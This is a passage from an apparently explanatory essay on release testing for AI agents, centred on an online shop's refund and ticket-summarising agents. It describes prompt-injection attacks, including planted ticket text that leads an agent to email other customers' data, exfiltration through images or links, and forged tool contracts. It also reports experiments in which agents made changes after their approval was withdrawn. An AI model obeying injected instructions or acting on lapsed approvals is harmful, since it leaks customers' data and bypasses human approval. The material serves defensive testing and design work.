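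To make this comparison, a team needs a record of each version's permissions. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format modelled on the component lists that companies keep for their software. It records an agent's tools, credentials, memory, freedom to act alone, approval steps and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval step. Their program found all 33 changes and labelled each correctly.

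That test was easy because the changes were to fields that the program compares. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. PocketOS would have declared its token as one for managing domains, so no comparison would have flagged it. Where possible, a team should therefore fill in the record from the systems that grant the permissions, then test whether those systems behave as recorded.

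For this test, engineers send forbidden calls straight to the handler, with no model involved. A model would get in the way. It might decline to make the call, and the test would pass even though the handler would have paid. The shop's list could include:

- a refund on another customer's order
- a refund of $30.01 when the shop owes $30
- a refund with the amount missing, negative or NaN
- a refund under the credentials of an employee who may only view orders
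- a $60 refund that uses a manager's approval for $30

Engineers should pair each forbidden call with a permitted one, such as a refund of exactly $30, because a broken handler that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also check the stand-in payment system's records, since a handler can move the money and still return an error. The handler and its policy must have the same settings as in production, because a call refused under a weak test credential might succeed under a more powerful live one.

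The team has to test the forbidden calls through every route to the same effect. Railway's dashboard and its API could both delete a volume, but only the dashboard delayed the deletion. If the shop enforces its refund limit in the harness, the handler on its own may accept any amount. The team then has to send the forbidden calls through the harness's check as well, and show that the agent has no credential that would let it bypass that check.

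The gate should require a refusal every time. One run of each call is usually enough, rather than the hundreds needed to measure an agent's success rate, because no model is choosing what to do. If the system refuses a call nine times and accepts it on the tenth, that suggests that one of several servers has an old policy or that the check fails under load, and either should block the release. Kim and Kang exposed DBHub's broken read-only mode by running calls in this way.

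If the baseline accepts a forbidden call too, the shop should restrict the tool in both versions until the handler refuses the call.

### Should this be left to run time?

A security engineer might object that permissions should be checked at run time, when the payment system can refuse a bad call. A release gate cannot inspect live calls, and it runs before anyone knows which customers, orders and accounts will exist next month.

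The objection is right about where the protection has to come from. The gate should test that the enforcement exists and still works after the change, because enforcement is software too and can have faults. SCOPEGATE accepted NaN until someone tested for it. Railway had a delay for deletions, but the API did not use it. Crane says Railway's chief executive first responded to the deletion with "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, but the deletion request came from a different company's agent and went directly to the API. Sending a forbidden call to the API would have tested the protection, whichever agent was calling the API.

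People create tokens and widen roles between releases, and the release gate does not catch those changes. The team should therefore rerun the forbidden-call tests on a schedule and after every permission change. The list of forbidden calls will always be incomplete, so the live system should refuse any call that its policy does not expressly allow.

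## Which failures of state should block a release?

A call that the policy expressly allows can still do damage, because its effect depends on more than its name and arguments. State means everything else on which the action depends. Four kinds matter most at a release gate:

- Session memory is what the harness keeps from earlier in a task. In one test, Kim and Kang had a model request a list of tasks from an empty session. After a reconnect, the same request reached a different session and returned the task stored there, in all three runs.
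- The records acted on can change between approval and action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. If someone then blocks the vendor, the update stays the same but the reason for allowing it has gone.
- The environment selected is the machine, account or directory where the call will run. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, lists a fault, since fixed, in which the agent OpenClaw could run a command on one machine after the user had approved it for another.
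- The version that will execute a waiting call may differ from the one the model read about. With GitHub's server, that decides whether a new repository is private by default (version 1.4) or public (1.3).

Tests that start every task afresh miss such failures, as Anthropic's missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour.

### Calls that change meaning while they wait

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how its agent software pauses at a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects it. If the person can't review the call right away, OpenAI advises developers to store the state of the run and continue the same run once the decision arrives. The tool's supplier can deploy a new version while the call is waiting for approval.

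Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex to handle the permissions. They built a tool with an optional recipient. In the first version, a call that named no recipient went to a harmless default, so the model sent an empty call. While the call waited for permission, they switched to a second version with a different default and sent a notice that the tool list had changed. Across four update patterns, the second version carried out all 12 held calls using the old arguments with their new meaning. Six control calls kept their original effect because the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly. Two calls under stricter controls stopped without any effect.

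The result of 12 out of 12 shows that the notice did not protect a waiting call. It doesn't measure how often real updates cause the problem, because the researchers designed this tool so that its meaning would reverse.

Two further experiments used the unmodified GitHub server. In one, Kim and Kang ran two copies of version 1.3 and two of version 1.4 behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests across servers. The load balancer sent each request to a random server. Whenever a call written for 1.4 reached 1.3, the result was a request for a public repository. Keeping each session on one version removed the fault.

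In the other, the model read the version 1.4 descriptor, which made repositories private by default, and sent only a repository name. While the call was held, Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers, replaced all four copies with version 1.3. Every held call then became a request for a public repository, although the tool's name and address had not changed.

This makes automatic rollback riskier than it looks. If slow replies trigger a rollback at night, a manager who approves the pending requests in the morning could make the company's code public. Making the repositories private again would not delete any copies that strangers had already made.

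### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang propose a rule they call formation-consistent dispatch. When the model forms a call, the harness fixes which versions of the tool may ever carry it out. Later events can shorten that list but never extend it. The rule works in six steps:

1. The harness stores the exact descriptors that the model read. A signed credential links each one to the code and configuration behind it, and the model never sees these credentials.
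2. When the model forms a call, the harness records the current version and at most one successor. The successor qualifies only if a reviewer has approved it for such calls, or if an analysis of its source code shows that this particular call would stay within its approved effects.
3. When the call is ready to run, a gateway between the harness and the tool sends it to the original version if that version still accepts calls. An operator can hide an old version from new sessions while it finishes older calls.
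4. To retire the original, the operator stops admitting calls to it and waits until every admitted call has a known outcome. The gateway puts admissions and the start of retirement in a strict order, so a call cannot slip in between them.
5. Only after retirement may the recorded successor run the call. If the record names no successor, the gateway refuses, and the agent must form a new call and obtain any approval again. Evidence that arrives after the model formed the call does not count.
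6. Immediately before the effect, a final guard checks that the code and configuration about to run are the ones the gateway chose.

The result of the source analysis in step 2 depends on the call as well as the release. For GitHub's server, a call with `private: true` passes this analysis under both versions, but a call that omits the field passes only under 1.4.

To compare this rule with blunter ones, the researchers ran one call of each kind three times. All six calls were approved under version 1.4. The researchers then retired 1.4, so only 1.3 could run them.

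| Rule for waiting calls | Completed with `private: true` | Completed without it | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning, which allows only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the whole replacement release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Approve the whole replacement release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The sample is effectively two calls, and repeating them adds little because the handler does the same thing each time. The comparison shows that the mechanism can separate safe calls from unsafe ones, but not how much waiting work it would save a company. The result also depends on a missing argument. If the harness had required `private: true` in every call, approving the whole release would have completed all six calls safely.

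The rule also assumes that we can trust the harness, the store of waiting calls, the gateway, the register of versions, the clock, the final guard, and the people who write the analysis rules, whom I would worry about most.

The analysis can check that the effects it predicts fall within the approval, but reviewers have only their judgement to tell them whether it has predicted every relevant effect. Operators must also register every setting that can change what the tool does, because changing an unregistered one could alter the tool's behaviour without creating a new version.

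The shop could not impose the rule on the payments company, whose servers would have to identify their versions and run the final guard. When one organisation controls the whole path, the checks add moderate overhead. On a single machine, they added less than half a millisecond to a typical call. Across three cloud machines, they added about 10 milliseconds, and with 32 simultaneous requests the system handled 62.7% as much traffic as it did without them.

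*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that authorisation should be tied to the implementation someone examined, not to the tool's name. For tools that run locally, it recommends fingerprinting the code and all its dependencies, so that any change triggers a new review. This would have detected the changed handlers in the Git and DBHub servers, but customers of a remote server don't have its code and so can't fingerprint it.

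### Simpler protections for waiting calls

The simplest protection is to finish the waiting calls before switching versions. Temporal, a platform for long-running software tasks, supports this for code that its customers run. Under its *Worker Versioning*, a "pinned" task completes on a single version, while an "auto-upgrade" task moves to the new code, so developers must keep the old and new code compatible. Temporal labels an old version "draining" while pinned tasks remain open and "drained" once they have all closed (*Sunset and garbage collection*).

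This would have completed all six GitHub calls privately. But a week-long approval keeps the old version running in the meantime, which is dangerous if the update fixes a security fault. In that case, the operator should cancel the waiting calls and have the agent create them again. The shop, however, cannot make the payments company wait.

Asking for approval again works without the supplier's help, but the harness has to know when to ask. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed approval decisions in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system, so a single expiry time would suit some tasks badly. It makes more sense to ask again when something the approval relied on has changed, even if the approved object has not. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in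 296 of 542 commits, the approved object stayed the same while files it depended on changed.

The new request also has to show the call's effect. GitHub's name-only call looks identical before and after the rollback, so a manager who approved it once will probably approve it again unless the screen shows that the repository will be public. Too many requests would weaken the check further. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found no limit on pending approvals in any of the seven cases where it could test for one, and in five harnesses a single model turn produced 20 requests.

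The same audit was able to test whether eight approval mechanisms tie the approval to what actually runs. Three did, one partly did, and four did not. OpenAI's Agents SDK was one of the three because it rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from the approved ones. That check wouldn't catch a changed handler, since the arguments in the GitHub calls never changed.

Sending security-relevant arguments explicitly is the easiest measure. In Kim and Kang's tests, `private: true` kept the request private even when the load balancer selected the wrong version. For the shop, a harness that rejects any refund call without an amount would remove the danger posed by the payments company's new default. The measure doesn't work if the handler has no input for the argument, as with the network setting in the older Azure server, and it cannot repair a handler that fails to enforce its own rules,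 as DBHub's did.

The harness should enforce the explicit arguments, because a prompt cannot control which version receives the call. When Kim and Kang relied on prompts alone, the models supplied safe arguments, but nine of 16 completed calls reached a different version from the one the model had read about. In eight trials, having the model reread the schema never led to a new request for the tool list.

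### Records that change before the agent acts

A waiting call can also go wrong when the records change but the tool does not. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice. The prompt told five models to make a change only if its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many of 36 attempts ended in an unauthorised change on a service that did not check the approval or its conditions.

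| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | A status tool the agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, followed a similar pattern, but its provider refused many of the requests. The agent could not discover some of the silent changes because it had no tool that revealed them. The status tool made these changes discoverable, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently after the change. A notice worked much better, though it can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent its own change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it.

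The service that makes the change is therefore the dependable place for the check. It can read the approval and the record in the same operation that writes the new value, so neither can change between the check and the write. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature and the coding agent OpenHands do not, by default, reread the approval or outside records when an approved tool call runs.

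### Plausible readings that are wrong

Rereading a record doesn't help if the tool returns the wrong one. Suppose the shop's agent has to cancel old unpaid orders but misspells the date filter's name. Some services ignore unrecognised filters and report success, so the agent would receive every unpaid order and might cancel them all.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) looked for this behaviour in 15 public research services and found at least one silent fault in 11. Ten ignored a filter with a plausible but wrong name. The worst case was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Others silently dropped a filter with a mistyped value or returned fewer records than the caller requested.

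Their remedy, SilentGuard, checks each reading against an invariant, a relationship that must hold if the service works properly. For example, suppose the shop has 500 orders from France, and customers returned 40 of them. The agent asks for the number of returned French orders, but the service ignores the word "returned" and answers 500. The harness then sends two more queries, one for French orders that customers did not return and one for all French orders. The returned and unreturned orders should add up to the total. If the service answers 500 to all three queries, they add up to 1,000 instead of 500, so at least one answer is wrong. The harness repeats this test for every condition in the query.

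If a result fails a check, the harness resends the original request once. If the new result also fails an exact check like this one, the harness withholds the number until an answer passes. Other checks are based on patterns in past replies, such as the usual range of a value, and can be wrong. When a result fails one of those, the harness shows it with a warning.

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on 36 counting tasks, with six kinds of fault planted in a catalogue of 400 records:

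| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Right answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Gave the model a checklist | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Warned the model after a failed check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

When another model judged a count suspect based on the check, the agent still reported it in 77.4% of cases. Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a fault and no protection, and in none with SilentGuard.

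SilentGuard gets these results by making the agent stop rather than helping it find the right answer. With a fault present, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and almost all the other responses were "cannot be determined". If a quarter of all runs had a fault, the agent would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without protection, it would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. For an agent about to cancel orders, stopping more often is usually better because a person can take over. But the experiment only tested question answering, so it doesn't show how agents behave when a withheld value interrupts a task that has already changed some records.

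The checks also miss some faults. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% on six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method. For example, a service that treats "equals" as "starts with" can return wrong counts that still add up. Live data can also cause false alarms, since a new order placed between two queries can make correct counts disagree.

Repairing the value automatically was more dangerous than withholding it. On the new faults, a version that tried to work out the right count another way returned 49 wrong repairs marked as verified.

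A simpler check may be enough for many tools. In a test on nine real services where the documentation gave one filter name wrongly, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, while rejecting any parameter missing from the service's published list cut them to 21.0%. The shop should start with that simpler check and reserve the extra queries for readings that lead to irreversible actions.

### Four release tests

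The tests need a stand-in for each tool that can run both the baseline and candidate versions and keep its records when switching between them. For a supplier's remote server, the shop may have to write the stand-in from the documentation, in which case the stand-in will not reproduce undocumented changes.

One test compares the final records with the expected ones. Before the run, engineers list every change the task should cause, and a program then looks for missing, altered and extra changes. Zhang and colleagues built a live version of this check, EffectMatch, which runs a database change inside a transaction, compares the result with the approved outcome, and undoes the change if they differ.

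In tests of EffectMatch on three database tasks, the faults were hidden inside the database, so the agent's commands looked correct. A checker that read only the commands accepted all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch rejected them all and accepted all nine correct runs. On 12 shopping, support and travel tasks, it rejected 117 faulty results that would have been accepted by a harness that undoes work only after a tool error. The researchers planted the faults and wrote the expected outcomes by hand, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how EffectMatch would handle faults that a team forgets to specify. EffectMatch also cannot undo an external payment that has gone through, but a release test can use a stand-in payment system.

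An agent can make an unauthorised change and still leave the records correct. In three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every attempt, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the database. The expected result should therefore include a valid approval at the moment of each change.

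Engineers also test the candidate by resuming sessions that started on the baseline. They pause these sessions before a tool call, during an approval and after a reply, then change one thing at a time: the tool version, the order, the approval, the session or the selected account. If the test environment can advance the clock, engineers don't need to wait for hours to pass, but the environment must also expire the caches that would expire in production.

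A mixed-version test covers the period when old and new servers run side by side. Random routing may never produce the dangerous combination, so engineers should force each pairing of old and new descriptors and handlers. GitHub's problem came from a new descriptor paired with an old handler, whereas the refund tool pays out $180 when an old descriptor is paired with the new handler.

Finally, engineers rehearse the rollback while work is in progress. They form calls under the candidate, hold them for approval, restore the baseline and then release the calls. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* describes a single command that resets a task and moves it to a chosen version, and a procedure for recovering tasks after a bad release. A rehearsal should count effects as well as inspect them, because the audit in *Approve What, Exactly?* found a harness that still executed a call twice after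 a rollback.

As with forbidden calls, one run of each combination is usually enough, because engineers can replay a saved call without a model. Timing faults are the exception. For example, when a call might arrive just as a version is retired, the test has to force each possible order of events.

| Result of the test | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| A waiting call has a security-relevant effect that its approval did not cover | Blocks the release |
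| The agent acts in the wrong session, account or environment | Blocks the release |
| Money, data or access changes after the approval has lapsed | Blocks the release |
| The final records contain an unexpected change to money, data or access | Blocks the release |
| The harness lets the agent act on a reading that failed an exact check | Blocks the release |
| The harness refuses a waiting call that would have been harmless | Counts it against a failure budget |
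| The agent stops although the reading was correct | Counts it against a failure budget |
| A check learned from past replies raises a warning | Sends the transcript to a person |

The limit on refusals matters because a candidate could meet all the hard conditions by doing nothing, as exact pinning would have in the GitHub comparison.

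## When should obedience to injected instructions block a release?

In prompt injection, an attacker misleads an agent by writing instructions into text that the agent reads as data. This works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish the parts that came from its operator. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same problem.

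In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect injection as instructions that arrive inside a document, tool result, ticket or web page that the agent retrieves. Tool descriptors are another channel that is easy to forget. The model reads every descriptor it is given, so a hostile one can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool.

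### How a new tool completes a dangerous combination

Willison warns against giving one agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". MCP users can easily assemble it by accident when they mix tools from different suppliers. A single server can also supply all three. In 2025, GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone could file, and publish what it found in a pull request.

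Suppose the shop runs a second agent, which summarises support tickets for staff. It has two tools, `read_ticket` and `get_account`. Planted text in a ticket might make the agent look up other customers, but their details would only appear in a summary on an employee's screen. A release then adds `send_email` so the agent can answer customers itself. The same planted text can now make the agent email those details to the attacker. The release doesn't change the model, the prompt or the two older tools, and `send_email` works as documented.

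A release can also supply the missing piece by adding untrusted text or private data. An agent that already reads accounts and sends email becomes dangerous when a release lets it read web pages. The change may not involve a new tool. If the handler behind `get_account` starts to return a delivery note that the customer typed, the agent receives untrusted text even though the tool's descriptor hasn't changed. The route by which data leaves can also be hard to spot. Willison points out that loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, can send stolen data to an attacker's server, so the shop should display those summaries as plain text.

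Tests of one model in two environments show how much the tools matter. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. The environments differ in more than their tools, but a team that had tested only the coding environment would have had no warning of the failures in the graphical interface.

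### A static check for the combination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

Meta requires human approval or some other reliable validation for an agent that needs all three properties. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send no information out. The shop's refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money, so it breaks Meta's rule, even though a payment to the original card leaks no data.

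Meta suggests that tools could declare these properties, and a release gate can read such declarations without running the agent. For the ticket agent, they would look like this:

| Tool | [A] Untrustworthy input | [B] Private data | [C] Change or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `get_account` | No | Yes | No |
| `send_email` (new) | No | No | Yes |

The program combines the properties of every tool available in a session. The baseline has two of these properties and the candidate has three, so the gate blocks the release until someone removes one property or adds a reliable check.

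The shop could do this in several ways. Staff could approve every email, but at one minute each, 2,000 emails a day would take 33 hours, and Meta warns that people may confirm without looking. The shop could allow replies only to the person who wrote the ticket, but that person may be the attacker. A better option is to restrict `get_account` to the logged-in customer's record and have the harness supply the customer's identity, so that nothing in the ticket can change it and an attacker can steal only their own data.

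For some tasks, the harness can change the agent's capabilities partway through. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An agent with long-term memory could read planted text in one session and act on it in another, so the gate should treat that memory as untrusted input.

The check depends on accurate labels, so someone has to notice that `get_account` now returns text written by customers. Meta also describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs), because an agent with two of the properties can still make serious mistakes.

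### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which planted text produces a forbidden action, but testers disagree about when an action counts. Some count any forbidden call the model tries to make, as Mellafe Zuvic did with 27 models, while others count only calls that take effect. If planted text makes the refund agent request an excessive payment in 30 of 1,000 tests, and the handler refuses every request, the rate is 3% by the first definition and zero by the second.

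A gate should record both attempted calls and completed effects. Completed effects measure the current danger to customers, while attempted calls indicate what would happen if the handler's check broke. Engineers count effects by inspecting the stand-in systems, as in the earlier tests.

Engineers should also record whether the agent finished the user's task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes experiments at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in which the filter PromptGuard discarded any email or document it flagged. PromptGuard blocked one kind of attack slightly better than the researchers' own method, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks because the discarded documents also contained information it needed.

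### Attackers who keep trying

A fixed test uses a prepared set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees what fails and rewrites the text. The same researchers trained small models with their method, PIPETTE, after which off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Adaptive attackers, who rewrote their text over about 250 tries, succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model was unprotected, so the 10% figure applies to known weak points. A gate that used only the fixed attacks would still have missed these adaptive successes.

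A large number of attacks can be misleading too. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After the model was retrained on PISmith's larger collection, new attacks succeeded on up to 19 of the 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 after retraining on RL-Hammer's. Chance could explain one gap of that size, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A team should therefore check how many different techniques a test contains, and keep some of them out of any training or prompt writing that precedes the test.

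Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Anyone who can open support tickets can easily make 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is a poor substitute for measurement. In a Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one strong attack to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The measured rates are probably lower because the scenarios differ in difficulty, as the coding tasks did. The gate should measure the success rate at a fixed number of attempts that a real attacker could make.

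The reported attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic published both rates for Claude Opus 4.8, after professional testers had made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. As VentureBeat explains, the per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the per-scenario rate is the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. With ten attempts in each environment, the per-scenario rate can be up to ten times the per-attempt rate.

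### Results for current models

Two main sets of results from 2026 give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. The first is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July. Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces the figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied the benchmark, but Anthropic published the comparison with its rivals. The second is from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models from many developers using private test items and attacks from public competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's main results.

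| Model | Published by | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

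Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on the tracker. The system card's 2.0% would have put Opus 5 ahead of both Gemini models, so either the two tests differ or the tracker's Claude results are worse than the system card's. Companies should therefore choose models based on the large differences in score, not the small ones at the top. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a score of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that replaced a leading model with that one or Nemotron would need far stronger protection around it.

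Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 worked, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. A gate that puts its test attacks only in the customer's chat message therefore tests only direct attacks, which these models resist more often.

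The most encouraging result is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is a real improvement, though it is still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Other testers also find attacks that work on the strongest models. PromptArmor, a security vendor, tests longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan also found successful attacks on Carbon, at a rate of 2.5%, which contradicts the claim to be the only one.

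### Hiding the tool until the agent needs it

Relying on the model to resist injected instructions leaves the agent with all its tools, and resistance need not reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. One small model completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before PIPETTE training and 64.95% after. But resistance only lowers the probability that the agent obeys an injected instruction. The alternative is to design the system so that the agent cannot make the dangerous call, however persuasive the injected text is.

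Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a design called risk-aware causal gating. ("Gating" here happens while the agent works, unlike a release gate.) It works as follows:

1. People write a contract for each tool, which lists what the tool needs, what it produces, its level of risk, and any fact that must be established before a risky call. For `send_email`, that fact is a confirmed recipient.
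2. Before each step, a program looks for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal. Every tool has a basic cost, and risky tools have a penalty on top.
3. The program shows the model only the next tools in that sequence. If a risky tool still lacks its required fact, the program hides it and offers a tool that can establish the fact.
4. If no trusted tool can establish it, the program stops and asks for a person.

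The model has no access to `send_email` when the user wants a summary of an email, because summarizing doesn't require sending anything. If the user wants to send a reply, the tool becomes available only after the agent has read the original message, confirmed the recipient and written a draft.

Iyer and Babu tested the design with a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction whenever it could see the tool it needed. When the agent could see all 100 tools, every attack succeeded. A simpler filter that ignored risk let through 25%, and causal gating let through none. Seven real models showed the same drop from 25% to zero. The 25% reflects how Iyer and Babu built the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. They also wrote the attacks and contracts, and they acknowledge that the design still needs a trial on an independent benchmark.

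How much usefulness is lost depends on the penalty for risk. With a low setting, the program withheld a necessary tool in half of the tasks that required a risky action, and the overall success rate fell from 100% to 89%. The default setting caused no task failures, but the real models used about 17% more tokens than with the simpler filter because of the extra confirmation steps.

The program would probably do worse in a shop than in the benchmark. Every benchmark task has a known goal, while a customer may write that a parcel is late and ask for a refund if it doesn't arrive by Friday. If the program reads the goal too narrowly, the agent never gets the refund tool. If it takes the goal from the ticket, an attacker can write a ticket that makes the dangerous tool necessary. Iyer and Babu's threat model excludes this case by assuming that the attacker cannot change the user's goal.

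Causal gating also doesn't prevent bad arguments to a permitted tool. The ticket agent has to answer nearly every customer, so `send_email` would become visible in nearly every session, and planted text could try to change the recipient or the contents. The shop would still need to check each call.

An attacker can also forge the contracts themselves. In a second paper, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) rewrote a dangerous tool's contract so that it appeared to reach the goal in one step. The program then showed the tool to the agent, and the attack succeeded for all eight tools they targeted. Falsifying only the risk label worked in at most a quarter of cases. Their remedy requires signed contracts, compares each with a trusted copy, and ignores any effect that the contract does not declare. An exhaustive search of 256 possible forgeries per tool found none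 that worked against the full remedy, though it had exposed a weakness in an earlier version. At a release gate, a supplier's change to a tool's declared requirements or results therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a new permission.

### Must the rate be zero?

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the dangerous combination. On this view, any nonzero rate should block a release. The usual reasoning for a failure budget also doesn't suit injection well, because attackers can exploit a rare failure deliberately. If 0.2% of an agent's replies are unclear, they annoy 0.2% of customers, but an attacker who finds a text that works 0.2% of the time can keep sending it, choose the most valuable target, and pass it on to others.

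The opposite view is that models now resist injection well enough for it to matter. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), said he was most excited that Opus 5 was "our least prompt injectable model yet". A rule requiring zero failures from models would also block every release, because even the best models in the table fail about 2% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* takes a middle position on an earlier Anthropic result, describing a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

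Much of this disagreement disappears if the rule applies to the effects of forbidden calls rather than to attempts. No one can guarantee that a model will never attempt a forbidden call, but a handler, a restricted credential or a hidden tool can ensure that the call has no effect. The gate can therefore require zero instances of the worst effects while allowing a measured rate of attempts.

| What planted text causes | Rule |
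|---|---|
| Private data reaches an outsider | Hard condition |
| Money goes to someone the shop does not owe | Hard condition |
| The agent deletes records that the shop cannot restore | Hard condition |
| The agent gives a ticket the wrong priority | Small failure budget |
| The agent attempts a forbidden call and the handler refuses it | Failure budget, with a comparison against the baseline |
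| The agent abandons a legitimate task | Failure budget |

To test the hard conditions, the shop can use Iyer and Babu's scripted agent. Engineers replace the model with a program that obeys every planted instruction, including instructions to misuse permitted tools, and connect it to the real handlers and stand-in systems. If the program manages to email one customer's record to another, the shop blocks the release. As with forbidden calls sent straight to the handler, the result doesn't depend on how often a model obeys such instructions. If the shop can't keep the scripted agent from doing harm without severely limiting the real agent, it should require staff to approve the calls in question or leave the tool out of the release.

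The budgets still require the real model and an adaptive attacker. Suppose a new model attempts forbidden calls in 20% of scenarios when the old one did so in 2%, and the handler refuses them all. The shop has lost no money and no customer would yet have noticed a difference, but the shop's safety now depends much more on one piece of software. That is a good reason to block the change until someone has reviewed the handler.

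## How should a gate test for duplicated actions?

A handler that refuses every forbidden call can still pay a legitimate refund twice. Suppose the shop's harness sends the payments company a request for a $30 refund and gets no reply within ten seconds. The request may have been lost, or the company may have paid and its reply been lost. Both cases produce the same timeout. If the harness retries, the customer may get $60, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

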